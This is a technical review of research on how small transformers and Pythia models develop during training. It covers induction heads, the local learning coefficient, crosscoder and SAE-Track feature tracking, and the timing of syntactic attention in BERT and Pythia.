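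The one-layer model also has a noticeable bump in its loss, following a change in its internal geometry between steps 400 and 900, so a bump can occur without induction heads. Olsson and colleagues saw no bump in theirs. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the plateau at the end of bigram learning more prominent in the two-layer model, because each bigram is more frequent when there are fewer distinct tokens. The small vocabulary may also explain the bump in the one-layer model.

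Other small transformers also learn simpler predictions first. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers trained to infer from each sequence which symbol tends to follow which. They began with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and then went through a rapid transition to using its bigram statistics. These statistics come from the context rather than the training data as a whole, so this isn't quite the order seen in language models.

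### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues didn't define their stages by n-grams or attention heads. They used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how precisely a model's weights must be set for it to perform as well as it does. Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the current one. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

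$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. With an LLC of 10, halving the permitted rise in loss shrinks the region by a factor of about 1,000.

If a change in any weight raises the loss quadratically, the LLC is half the number of weights. A weight that has no effect contributes nothing, and one that raises the loss in proportion to the fourth power of a small change contributes a quarter instead of a half. One can therefore think of the LLC as an effective parameter count and a measure of complexity. Making every side of a quadratic valley ten times steeper leaves the LLC unchanged, so it doesn't measure steepness.

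The researchers estimate it by randomly perturbing the weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the checkpoint, and recording the average rise in loss. They smooth the curve of these estimates over training and place a stage boundary wherever it levels off. The theory assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true in the middle of training, though the estimates are stable in practice. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and whether time is on a logarithmic scale.

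The method doesn't require knowing in advance what the model will learn, so the match between its stage boundaries and changes in bigrams and attention heads is informative. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the run with five random seeds and found the first four stages in each. However, they looked for the matching changes after they had found the stages. A feature's own curve is a better guide to when it forms than the nearest stage boundary.

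### Previous-token heads and the two parts of the bump

In this small model, changes in the LLC divide what Olsson and colleagues treated as a single phase change into two stages. The LLC falls during LM3, while previous-token heads are forming. The loss changes only slightly in this stage, so someone with only the loss curve would probably miss it. The LLC rises again during LM4, when the induction heads form and the loss drops.

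To follow the previous-token heads, Hoogland and colleagues gave the model 10,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid from the last token to the one before it. Some first-layer heads already showed a slight increase during LM2. In the two heads that would become part of the induction circuit, the score climbed through LM3 and LM4. The prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads then rose during LM4, and the in-context learning score improved with them. (The appendix describes prefix matching as attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, not to the token after it. This is probably a slip, since a head that did this would copy the wrong token.)

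Previous-token heads thus form about 2,000 steps, or 0.2 billion tokens, before induction heads. This order is expected, since induction heads use the output of previous-token heads. Before induction heads exist, a model probably forms previous-token heads because they help with n-grams. Predicting from the last two tokens requires information about the previous one. Their scores continue to rise during LM4, as we would expect if their use in induction then strengthened them further.

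The connection between the two layers starts even earlier. Hoogland and colleagues measured how well the output of an earlier head $h_1$ lines up with what a later head $h_2$ reads when forming its keys, using the K-composition score from Elhage and colleagues:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_{OV}$ determines what a head writes, $W_{QK}$ determines where it attends, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. For the heads that later form the induction circuit, this score starts to rise around step 2,000 and climbs faster from about step 8,500. By this measure, the circuit begins to form more than 6,000 steps before any head shows induction.

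One could therefore date the start of induction in this run to step 2,000 from the weights, step 6,500 from previous-token attention or step 8,500 from prefix matching. The induction heads themselves begin to form only at step 8,500, and the two earlier changes are best described as preparation.

Steps 6,500 and 8,500 differ by a factor of only 1.3, so a similar gap could easily fall between two of Pythia's early checkpoints.

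Nobody has fully explained why the model becomes simpler while it is building half of a new circuit. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the paper, calls this fall in the LLC "mysterious", although it interprets such falls in general as a form of compression, in which a model discards information while performing equally well.

### How the heads become different

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of one head at a time in the same model, holding all the other weights fixed. They also classified the 16 heads by their behavior at the end of training. Two are previous-token heads, one attends to the current token, and two are induction heads. The other 11 are "multigram heads", which mainly help to predict common sequences of tokens. Unlike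 the tokens in an n-gram, the tokens in a multigram needn't be adjacent.

The heads' LLC curves are similar at first and then separate. Clustering the heads by the shapes of these curves alone gives the same groups as sorting them by function. In the second layer, multigram heads that have memorised more sequences have higher LLCs, while the induction heads have low ones. This makes sense because copying whatever followed the current token last time takes only a short rule, while memorising common phrases takes a long list.

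At step 8,500, just before the induction heads form, the heads that will become induction heads and previous-token heads still help to predict simple multigrams. By the end of training, they have taken on their final roles. Removing the same head at an early and a late checkpoint would therefore test two different functions.

One of the two induction heads matters more than the other for code and for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues infer from the LLC curves that the two heads developed in-context learning at different times.

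### When classes of tokens separate

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, asked when the model starts to treat different kinds of token differently. They used the same small transformer and three more runs with different seeds. They measured susceptibility, which is how a head's weights affect the prediction of a particular next token. A head supports the prediction if small changes to its weights that worsen the model's overall loss also make that token less likely, and suppresses it if such changes make the token more likely.

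With 16 heads, every token in its context gets 16 such numbers. The researchers computed these for 260,000 tokens and mapped them at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that places similar points close together. They coloured the tokens by class: beginnings, middles and ends of words, numbers, brackets and similar delimiters, formatting marks, spacing, and tokens that complete a repeated pair.

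At step 900 the classes are almost completely mixed. Nearly 99 percent of the variation lies along one direction, which reflects whether the heads as a group support or suppress a token. Between steps 900 and 9,000 the classes' average susceptibilities diverge rapidly. Word beginnings and word endings move towards opposite ends of the map, and a group of spacing tokens splits off. Much of this happens before the induction heads form, though the map still looks scrambled at step 9,000.

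The clear bands of colour appear between steps 9,000 and 17,500, along with the induction heads. Tokens that complete a repeated pair move to one side and word endings move to the other. Among the repeated-pair tokens, the share of variation along this second direction rises from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. The averages for these tokens began to change slowly around step 2,000, at roughly the same time as the composition scores, and then changed quickly from shortly before step 10,000.

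The model thus begins to separate several classes of token before the landmark, but the arrangement seen at the end of training forms during it. Part of this is true almost by definition, because induction heads support repeated pairs while the other heads tend to suppress them, so tokens in those pairs are bound to stand out once induction heads exist. This does not explain the earlier separation of word beginnings from word endings.

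All four runs end with similar maps, and the averages for each class follow similar curves. The heads responsible differ, however, with two induction heads in two of the runs and only one in the other two. Wang, Baker and colleagues used the same four checkpoints for every run, although the stage boundaries differ slightly between seeds, so the maps don't show whether the runs match in the small details of timing.

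UMAP doesn't preserve distances across the whole picture, so the maps can be misleading. The researchers varied its settings and ignored any structure that didn't appear in every version. The average susceptibilities, which don't depend on UMAP, support the main sequence. How far that sequence applies to larger models, or to models with MLPs, is unknown.

### Token-level learning after the landmark

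Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in LM5, but their measures were not designed to detect every change. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that the way the model handles multigrams keeps changing long after the induction heads form.

Text generated by a one-layer transformer contains only the simple patterns that such a model can learn, so each head's LLC on this text measures how much the head contributes to simple multigrams. From about the end of LM3, multigram heads in the first layer begin to lose information about these simple multigrams and start to support multigram heads in the second layer, which specialise in more complex sequences.

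For example, one second-layer head helps predict closing brackets. The researchers removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to what this head reads. This made its predictions for nested brackets worse, but only once the first-layer heads had started to change roles during training. For unnested brackets, the same intervention did some harm during LM4 and little by the end of LM5.

The composition scores between these two sets of heads also start to rise in LM4, so the model is building a second two-layer circuit at the same time as the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues were concerned about this kind of coincidence. While the multigram heads become more connected with each other, their connection with the induction heads weakens, so there is little sign that the new circuit works through induction.

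Spacing tokens also change late. The group that splits off by step 9,000 consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces and line breaks. By the end of training, the model arranges these tokens by how many spacing tokens precede them, which suggests that it has learned to count them. On the map they form a fin, which rejoins one part of the main body by step 17,500 and another part later. In two of the four runs the group never splits off, though all four end with a fin. The group may also be prominent because the small vocabulary makes separate spacing tokens common.

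Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models end up relying more on 5-grams and less on word frequency than smaller ones do. The largest Pythia models also move furthest from what the three simple predictors can explain, while their scores on standard benchmarks rise above those of the smaller models. All the models still give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify. Chang and Bergen (2025), cited by Michaelov and colleagues, found that the components that compute bigrams persist in Pythia throughout training, though they become less effective and less distinct.

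## Features followed through Pythia's training with crosscoders

Researchers have to know in advance what to look for when they compare a model with an n-gram table or score its heads on repeated tokens. They don't need to with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each token. Many of these directions turn out to be recognisable features. But an autoencoder describes a single checkpoint. If we train one on each checkpoint, feature 500 in the first is unrelated to feature 500 in the second. Matching the features afterwards is unreliable, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features.

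A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues used crosscoders to follow tens of thousands of features through Pythia's training in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). Most of the features the models learned began to form around step 1,000. This is very close to the induction-head landmark, although the paper doesn't compare the two.

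### How a crosscoder follows one feature

Take one token $x$ in one document. Each checkpoint $\theta$ reads the document and produces its own activation vector $a^\theta(x)$ at that token. The crosscoder has a separate encoder for each checkpoint, and it adds their outputs together:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, so only a few entries of $f(x)$ remain. Entry $i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token, and all the checkpoints share it. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

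$$\hat a^{\theta}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes at checkpoint $\theta$. This vector can grow, shrink or rotate between checkpoints, but the feature still represents the same property of the text because all checkpoints share its activations.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\theta}\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\theta}\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert\big).$$

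The first term is the reconstruction error at every checkpoint. The second penalizes each feature used, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The penalty $\Omega$ rises and then levels off, so a strong contribution is penalized only a little more than a moderate one. It applies to the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

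Suppose that a model has a feature for plural nouns at step 2,000 but not at step 64. The crosscoder detects the feature on "teachers" from the later checkpoints' activations, and the decoder for step 64 receives the same feature activation. A sizeable decoder vector for step 64 would add something that the model's activations at that step don't contain, and would also incur the penalty. Training therefore shrinks this vector almost to nothing. This is why the length of the decoder vector, or decoder norm, shows how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

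The paper's crosscoders differ slightly from these equations. A feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its activation times its decoder norm exceeds a learned threshold. As a side effect, absent features keep a small positive decoder norm, so Ge and colleagues treat norms below 0.3 as near zero when they measure how long features last.

One test of the decoder norm used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For each feature in a 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M, a probe was trained at every checkpoint to predict whether the feature was active on a given token. Probe error fell as the decoder norm rose, with a mean correlation of -0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.153 across features. The norm is thus a good guide to how well a linear classifier can detect a feature at a given checkpoint, though it works much less well for some features.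 A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this test doesn't establish that a feature is causally relevant.

Only the shape of a feature's decoder-norm curve is meaningful. Doubling a feature's decoder vectors at every checkpoint and halving its activations would give the same reconstruction, so comparing two features' norms reveals little about their relative importance. The paper's overview plots therefore show each feature's curve rescaled to a maximum of one.

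### Features present from the start, and features that emerge

The main crosscoders cover layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Each uses 32 checkpoints, including all 20 public ones from before step 10,000. The dictionaries contain up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Although the crosscoders share feature activations across checkpoints, they reconstruct the model's activations at each checkpoint about as well as autoencoders trained on that checkpoint alone.

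Most of the curves follow one of two patterns. "Initialisation features" are present before training. They drop suddenly and recover around step 128 (0.27 billion tokens), then slowly fade. "Emergent features" start to form around step 1,000 and peak at various points after that, though a few appear only late in training.

Even a network with random weights has features. Different tokens start out as different random vectors, which the residual stream carries to later layers, so a dictionary can find a direction for a common token before training begins. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M are of this kind.

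The number of features a crosscoder finds that peak early and then decay depends on which checkpoints it includes. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, using the final matrix that converts a model's last activations into logits. In Pythia 1B, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed, but this share fell to 0.02 percent when every checkpoint before step 256 was left out. Eight of the 32 checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are from step 64 or earlier, so the share of initialisation features they found probably depends on this choice too. They found the same trends when they repeated the analysis with every other checkpoint, but this thinned out the early and late checkpoints alike.

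Most emergent features in Pythia-160M have a decoder norm above 0.3 in more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints, or at least 20. Only 21 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so each of these features must have passed 0.3 by step 2,000. Any that hadn't passed it before step 1,000 can have been below it in at most one checkpoint since. Some features appear abruptly, while others build up over a long stretch of training.

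The decoder vectors also change direction. On average, an emergent feature's direction before step 1,000 is nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to its direction afterwards. The vector then rotates more slowly, and at the end of training its direction is still similar to what it was just after step 1,000. Ge and colleagues call this a universal turning point. The near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it appears, because a feature that hasn't formed yet has no meaningful direction, and two unrelated vectors in a 768-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. A sharp rotation in features that were strongly present both before and after step 1,000 would be stronger evidence.

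The output matrix gives better evidence that much of the model reorganises at this time. He et al. combined six measures of how its features change between checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the changes coincide most strongly between about steps 512 and 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). The largest movement comes slightly earlier on measures that don't depend on a dictionary, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512.

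### How close step 1,000 is to the landmark

By step 1,000 of Pythia's training, or 2.1 billion tokens, the induction heads of Pythia 1B are already strong, having started to form near step 400. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they studied, which had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The general rise in new features therefore falls within the phase change or very close to it.

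He and colleagues similarly note that the output matrix reorganises close to the phase change that Olsson and colleagues reported. They also confirm that Pythia's learning-rate warm-up ends inside this window, at step 1,430. In a small model they trained themselves, halving the warm-up didn't noticeably change when the output features peaked, though they ran each condition only once.

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so we can't tell whether the induction heads or the other features formed first. Choosing checkpoints on either side of the phase change doesn't solve this. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia 1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Induction rises most steeply between the first two, but a feature found at 4 billion tokens and not at 1 billion could have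 formed at any point in that interval.

Ge and colleagues found the same turn near step 1,000 in two further runs of Pythia-160M with different random seeds. They also tried a GPT-2 model, which makes a more interesting comparison because it trained on only about a quarter as many tokens per step. Its emergent features also began to rise around step 1,000, but for this model that is only about 0.5 billion tokens. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should begin to form near step 780 in a model with this batch size and context length, compared with step 390 in Pythia. These are the dates in steps and in billions of tokens:

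| Model | Predicted start of induction heads | Emergent features begin to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | step 390 (0.8) | about step 1,000 (2.1) |
| GPT-2 | step 780 (0.4) | about step 1,000 (0.5) |

Induction heads and features both form after fewer tokens in GPT-2 than in Pythia, so features don't need a fixed amount of text to form. The results from the two models are consistent with features forming soon after induction heads, but equally consistent with features forming after a fixed number of training updates, regardless of when induction heads form.

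### What the model learns before step 1,000

Loss falls steeply before step 1,000, so if most features haven't formed by then, something else must explain the drop. Ge and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the models' predictions and unigram and bigram distributions estimated from 10 million tokens. Both divergences quickly fell to low values early in training, at about the time the loss approached the minimum achievable with unigram or bigram statistics alone. They conclude that training has a statistical phase, in which the model learns little except unigrams and bigrams, followed by a phase in which it learns features.

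The order agrees with the evidence from n-gram studies, but the division is probably less clean than this suggests. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues tested 35 broad word categories, such as animal nouns. By step 1,000, a linear probe could identify all of them from the rows of the output matrix, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. A model could learn much of this from bigrams, since words of the same kind tend to follow the same words. Still, the model organises its vocabulary partly by meaning before most of the emergent features in the middle layer appear.

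The features' use of space also changes around step 1,000. A model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Ge and colleagues measure how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is its decoder vector at one checkpoint and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature that is orthogonal to all the others scores 1. Two features of equal strength that point in the same direction score a half each.

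The total dimensionality of all features falls and then rises around the turning point. In the largest crosscoder on Pythia-160M, it eventually reaches about 70 percent of the available dimensions. The total for Pythia-6.9B also falls and then rises, but ends lower, probably because its dictionary is small for such a large model. According to the paper, the initialisation features pack more closely together, which leaves room for the emergent ones. That would explain the dip, but no experiment tests this explanation directly, and the total depends on the size of the dictionary.

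More complex features tend to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the text that activated each one most. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with peak time (p = 0.002), so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Complexity may be less closely related to when features start to form, since most begin to rise at around the same time.

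### Why do "induction features" appear so late?

Ge and colleagues looked for features of known types in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000 (2 to 10 billion tokens). Induction features appeared mostly at steps 10,000 to 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens), which seems to conflict with all the other evidence on the timing of induction.

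Aoyama and colleagues included Pythia-6.9B when fitting their formula and found no effect of model size, so its induction heads should start to form near step 400. Its induction features therefore appear at least ten times later, and in some cases more than a hundred times later. The crosscoder paper notes that previous-token features come before induction features, as expected, but doesn't discuss the delay between induction heads and induction features.

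The previous-token features also appear later than the matching heads. Those heads must exist by the time induction begins, but the features appear only from step 1,000. Since features lag behind heads in both cases, part of the delay may come from how the study finds and dates features.

A feature counts as an induction feature if, in text of the form A B … A B, it is active on the second A but not the first at least 20 times across the 20 text samples that activate it most. This rule is based only on where the feature is active, not on whether it raises the probability of B.

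Early copying could easily fail this test. When an induction head processes the second "New" in a document about New York, it pushes the output towards "York". A dictionary might represent this with a feature meaning "the next token is York". But the model also predicts "York" after the first "New", from bigram statistics alone, so the same feature is active there and the rule excludes it. A feature that was active throughout the second copy of any repeated passage would pass. The rule therefore favours features specific to repetition, which may well form later than the copying.

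The crosscoder can also make a feature seem to have formed later than it did. In the 98,304-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long stretches of repeated text and help with induction. Each appears and disappears abruptly during training, and no two exist at the same time. They searched dictionaries of different sizes for features that point in similar directions. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature is active at each checkpoint, whatever the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries divide the same period of training among more features.

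The model thus has some representation of repeated text from about 4 billion tokens onward, not long after the induction heads form. Looking only at the last of the three features would make this representation seem to appear much later. If features also split this way in Pythia-6.9B, some of its late induction features may continue earlier ones. Splitting mainly affects features active on many tokens. The same study identifies "context-sensitive" features partly by how often they are active, so splitting may also make their dates too late. These features, too, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

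The paper searches for similar features only in Pythia-160M. Repeating the search on Pythia-6.9B would directly test whether the dictionary has split one feature into several. It has if each late induction feature has a predecessor that points in the same direction and disappears as the late feature appears.

Using peak times could make the delay look longer. Most emergent features begin to rise around step 1,000 but peak at very different times, and the paper doesn't define which point on a curve counts as "appearing". If the induction features also start to rise near step 1,000 and the paper's ranges mostly reflect when they become strong, then much of the gap comes from comparing a start with a peak. This can't explain features that are absent until late in training.

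The choice of layer is a less convincing explanation. A crosscoder on layer 16 can't detect what heads in higher layers write, so it may miss some induction features. But at least one strong induction head in Pythia-1B is only about a quarter of the way up the model. If Pythia-6.9B has similar heads, their output should reach layer 16 as soon as they form, unless the layers in between transform it. Missing the higher heads would reduce the number of induction features the crosscoder finds, but wouldn't necessarily make the rest appear later.

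Dictionary size may matter more. Relative to model width, the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder is one-sixteenth the size of the largest Pythia-160M crosscoder, so it has less room for rare or weak features and could miss an early, weak induction feature. Enlarging the dictionary might not date features more accurately, though, because larger dictionaries also split features more.

Some of the late features may be new. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuits formed with those present at the end of training. Only about a third of all the heads identified at either point appeared at both. Some strong early heads lost their induction behaviour, and other heads became induction heads late in training. Removing groups of heads showed that some of the early ones had stopped contributing to induction, while others still mattered because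 they had taken on the related task of detecting repeated tokens. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that the heads involved in a task can change late in training even though the overall method stays the same.

New heads may write in new directions, and a crosscoder could register these as new features. The model could also become more selective about when to copy, for instance by learning which kinds of text tend to repeat.

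The evidence is too weak to pick a single cause, but splitting and the detection rule together probably explain much of the delay, along with some real turnover among the heads. The late dates show when features specialised for repeated text appear in one dictionary, so they don't establish that Pythia-6.9B learns to copy only after 21 billion tokens.

### A second way of following features

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the Xu who studied attention heads) follows features with a method called SAE-Track. The method trains an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one. Because each autoencoder needs only small adjustments, a feature usually keeps its number, and often its meaning, from one checkpoint to the next.

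A crosscoder can split one lasting feature into several, while SAE-Track tends to make the opposite error, in which the latent at a given index drifts from one feature to another. Results on which the two methods agree are therefore less likely to be artifacts of either one.

The main experiments cover an early layer of Pythia-410M. Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, such as one for the word "century", from concept-level features, such as one that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()". In the three phases they describe, the model first has token-level features and noise, then concept-level features emerge, and finally both kinds stabilize.

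To measure how far a feature has formed, they take the tokens that activate it most at the end of training and go back to see how similar the model's activations on those tokens were at each earlier checkpoint:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{Sim}}(\text{feature } i\text{'s top tokens at } t) - \overline{\text{Sim}}(\text{random tokens}).$$

Token-level features score high from the start, while concept-level features start low, rise and then level off, mostly without an abrupt jump. The pattern was broadly the same in other layers, in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and in two GPT-2 models. It also held when the researchers tracked features backwards from the final autoencoder, so it isn't just a result of the direction of tracking.

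In the untrained model, for example, the examples that most activate one feature for the word "firm" include both "oil firm" and "a firm threat". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, or about 10 to 23 billion tokens, most refer to companies, but "a firm mattress" is still among them. At the end of training, they all refer to companies. The model is still separating the two meanings in this feature well after induction heads form.

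SAE-Track and the crosscoders both show that features for single tokens are present from the start and that more abstract ones develop during training. Their results on timing match less closely. Xu and colleagues give no exact boundaries for their phases, and their examples of the middle phase also come from steps 5,000 to 11,000, well after the crosscoders' turning point at step 1,000. The two results may still be compatible, since a feature can begin to rise at step 1,000 and still be forming at step 10,000. But SAE-Track provides no independent evidence that features start to form at the landmark.

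The decoder vectors in SAE-Track keep rotating after a feature's meaning has settled, and they stabilise fully only late in training. The crosscoders show a similar slow rotation after step 1,000. A change in a feature's direction is therefore not a reliable sign that its meaning has changed, and the step at which the direction settles is a poor estimate of when the feature formed.

The GPT-2 runs would allow a much better test of timing than Pythia because the checkpoints Xu and colleagues list are only 50 steps apart between steps 100 and 2,000. A crosscoder fitted to these checkpoints, together with prefix-matching scores for the same run, could show whether the emergent features begin to rise before or after the induction heads.

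## Grammar around the landmark

A fluent English speaker continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Researchers look for this kind of knowledge in three different parts of a language model's workings and call all three "syntax".

Some researchers study grammar in language models by looking for attention heads that attend mostly between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. This pattern is called syntactic attention structure. Others look for features. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, a feature might mark "keys" as a plural noun or "to the cabinet" as a phrase that separates the subject from its verb. Others use tests such as BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model's accuracy is the share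 of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50 percent.

A model can have any one of these without the others, so each needs its own date in training. The model may assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "keys" because "keys are" is a common pair of words, and a head may attend to the subject without affecting the choice of verb.

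### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that BERT learns grammar abruptly. BERT is an older kind of transformer, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The researchers trained a 12-layer version with three different random seeds and hid 15 percent of the tokens.

They compared the attention heads with dependency parses of newspaper text. In a dependency parse, every word except one has a parent, the word it modifies or completes. In "ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests". The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent receives the strongest attention link in the head best at that type of relation.

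BERT's loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score shot up at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP began its own sharp rise later, while the loss was still falling. To date each rise, Chen and colleagues looked for the point where the curve $f$ bends upwards most sharply:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta) - 2f(t) + f(t-\Delta)\big].$$

This comes close to dating the onset, and the researchers used the same rule for both measures. The order was the same in all three runs, and the rises were still abrupt when continuous measures replaced accuracy. The learning-rate warm-up had ended by step 10,000, so it can't explain the timing.

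They then changed how much attention the model paid to grammatically related words by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. These are the averages after 100,000 steps:

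| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention throughout training, neither abrupt rise clearly appeared. They conclude that the model needs syntactic attention to acquire complex grammar. The experiment supports some dependence, but the penalty discourages attention between closely related words, which must be useful for much besides grammar, and the loss also got worse. Even with the penalty, the model scored well above chance.

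Promoting syntactic attention left accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, unchanged. Across random seeds, the strength of syntactic attention showed no correlation with the model's capabilities. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of it and gains nothing from more.

Surprisingly, the brief suppression slightly improved the model, though the advantage stopped being significant in longer runs. With suppression in place, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention. If they are right, the usual timing of syntactic attention depends partly on what else the model could be learning at that point.

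The study didn't measure induction heads, so it can't show whether grammar is learned before or after they form. BERT doesn't predict the next token, so its steep fall in loss isn't the loss bump seen in ordinary language models. BERT took at least 20,000 updates to reach this fall, whereas the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained reached their phase change in only a few thousand. Comparing them by token count could mislead, since BERT's fall took place between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens (at 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step), inside the window that Olsson and colleagues gave for the phase change. By analogy, the BERT results suggest a hypothesis to test in next-token models, that syntactic attention forms first and correct grammatical choices follow soon after.

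### Syntactic attention and induction in the same models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, measured syntactic attention and induction heads in the same next-word models. They wanted to know why language models' predictions match human reading times best early in training and less well afterward. Their first experiment compares when that peak occurs with when syntactic attention heads and induction heads appear.

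They used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and trained small GPT-2-style models with at most two layers for 10 billion tokens. The small models have checkpoints at 500,000 tokens, at each doubling up to 256 million, and then every 500 million tokens.

The attachment score needs a small change for these models, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. For each head, Aoyama and Wilcox find the word that shares the strongest attention link with word $x$, whether $x$ attends to it or it attends to $x$. For each type of grammatical relation $R$, such as subject or adjectival modifier, they then select the head that identifies the most parents correctly. If $\hat f_R(x)$ is that head's guess for the parent of $x$, the score is

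$$\mathrm{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R \sum_{(x,y)\in R} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f_R(x) = y\big]}{\sum_R |R|}.$$

For induction, they take the highest prefix-matching score of any head. Each event gets the date of the first checkpoint at which its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Their appendices also describe the course of both scores and of BLiMP accuracy:

| Model | Attachment score | Prefix matching | BLiMP accuracy |
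|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, two layers | Rises between 16 and 64 million tokens | Rises at 64 million | Rises from 4 million to 1 billion, with a pause at about 32 to 64 million |
| Pythia | Crosses at about 512 million | Induction heads emerge between 1 and 2 billion | Rises suddenly just after 512 million |

(The Pythia figures appear to use binary millions, so 512 million is step 256, or 0.54 billion tokens in the decimal count used elsewhere here.)

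In Pythia, then, syntactic attention comes before induction. Different thresholds could produce this order artificially, but Xu's measurements and Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider's formula both indicate that induction had not yet begun at step 256.

The order is unclear in the small models. Their attachment score rises over a stretch that ends at the checkpoint where prefix matching jumps, with only one checkpoint in between, so the two rises may have started together. Aoyama and Wilcox treat the two scores as signs of a single transition. That may be adequate for explaining reading times, but in Pythia the crossings differ by a factor of two to four in tokens.

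Another problem with the attachment score is that many grammatical relations connect neighbouring words, as in "the dog" or "ugly nests". A previous-token head, which attends to the preceding token regardless of grammar, would find a fair share of these parents. Such heads form shortly before induction heads, so they could account for part of syntax's apparent lead over induction. Calculating the score only for words whose parent is at least two or three words away would be one way to check this.

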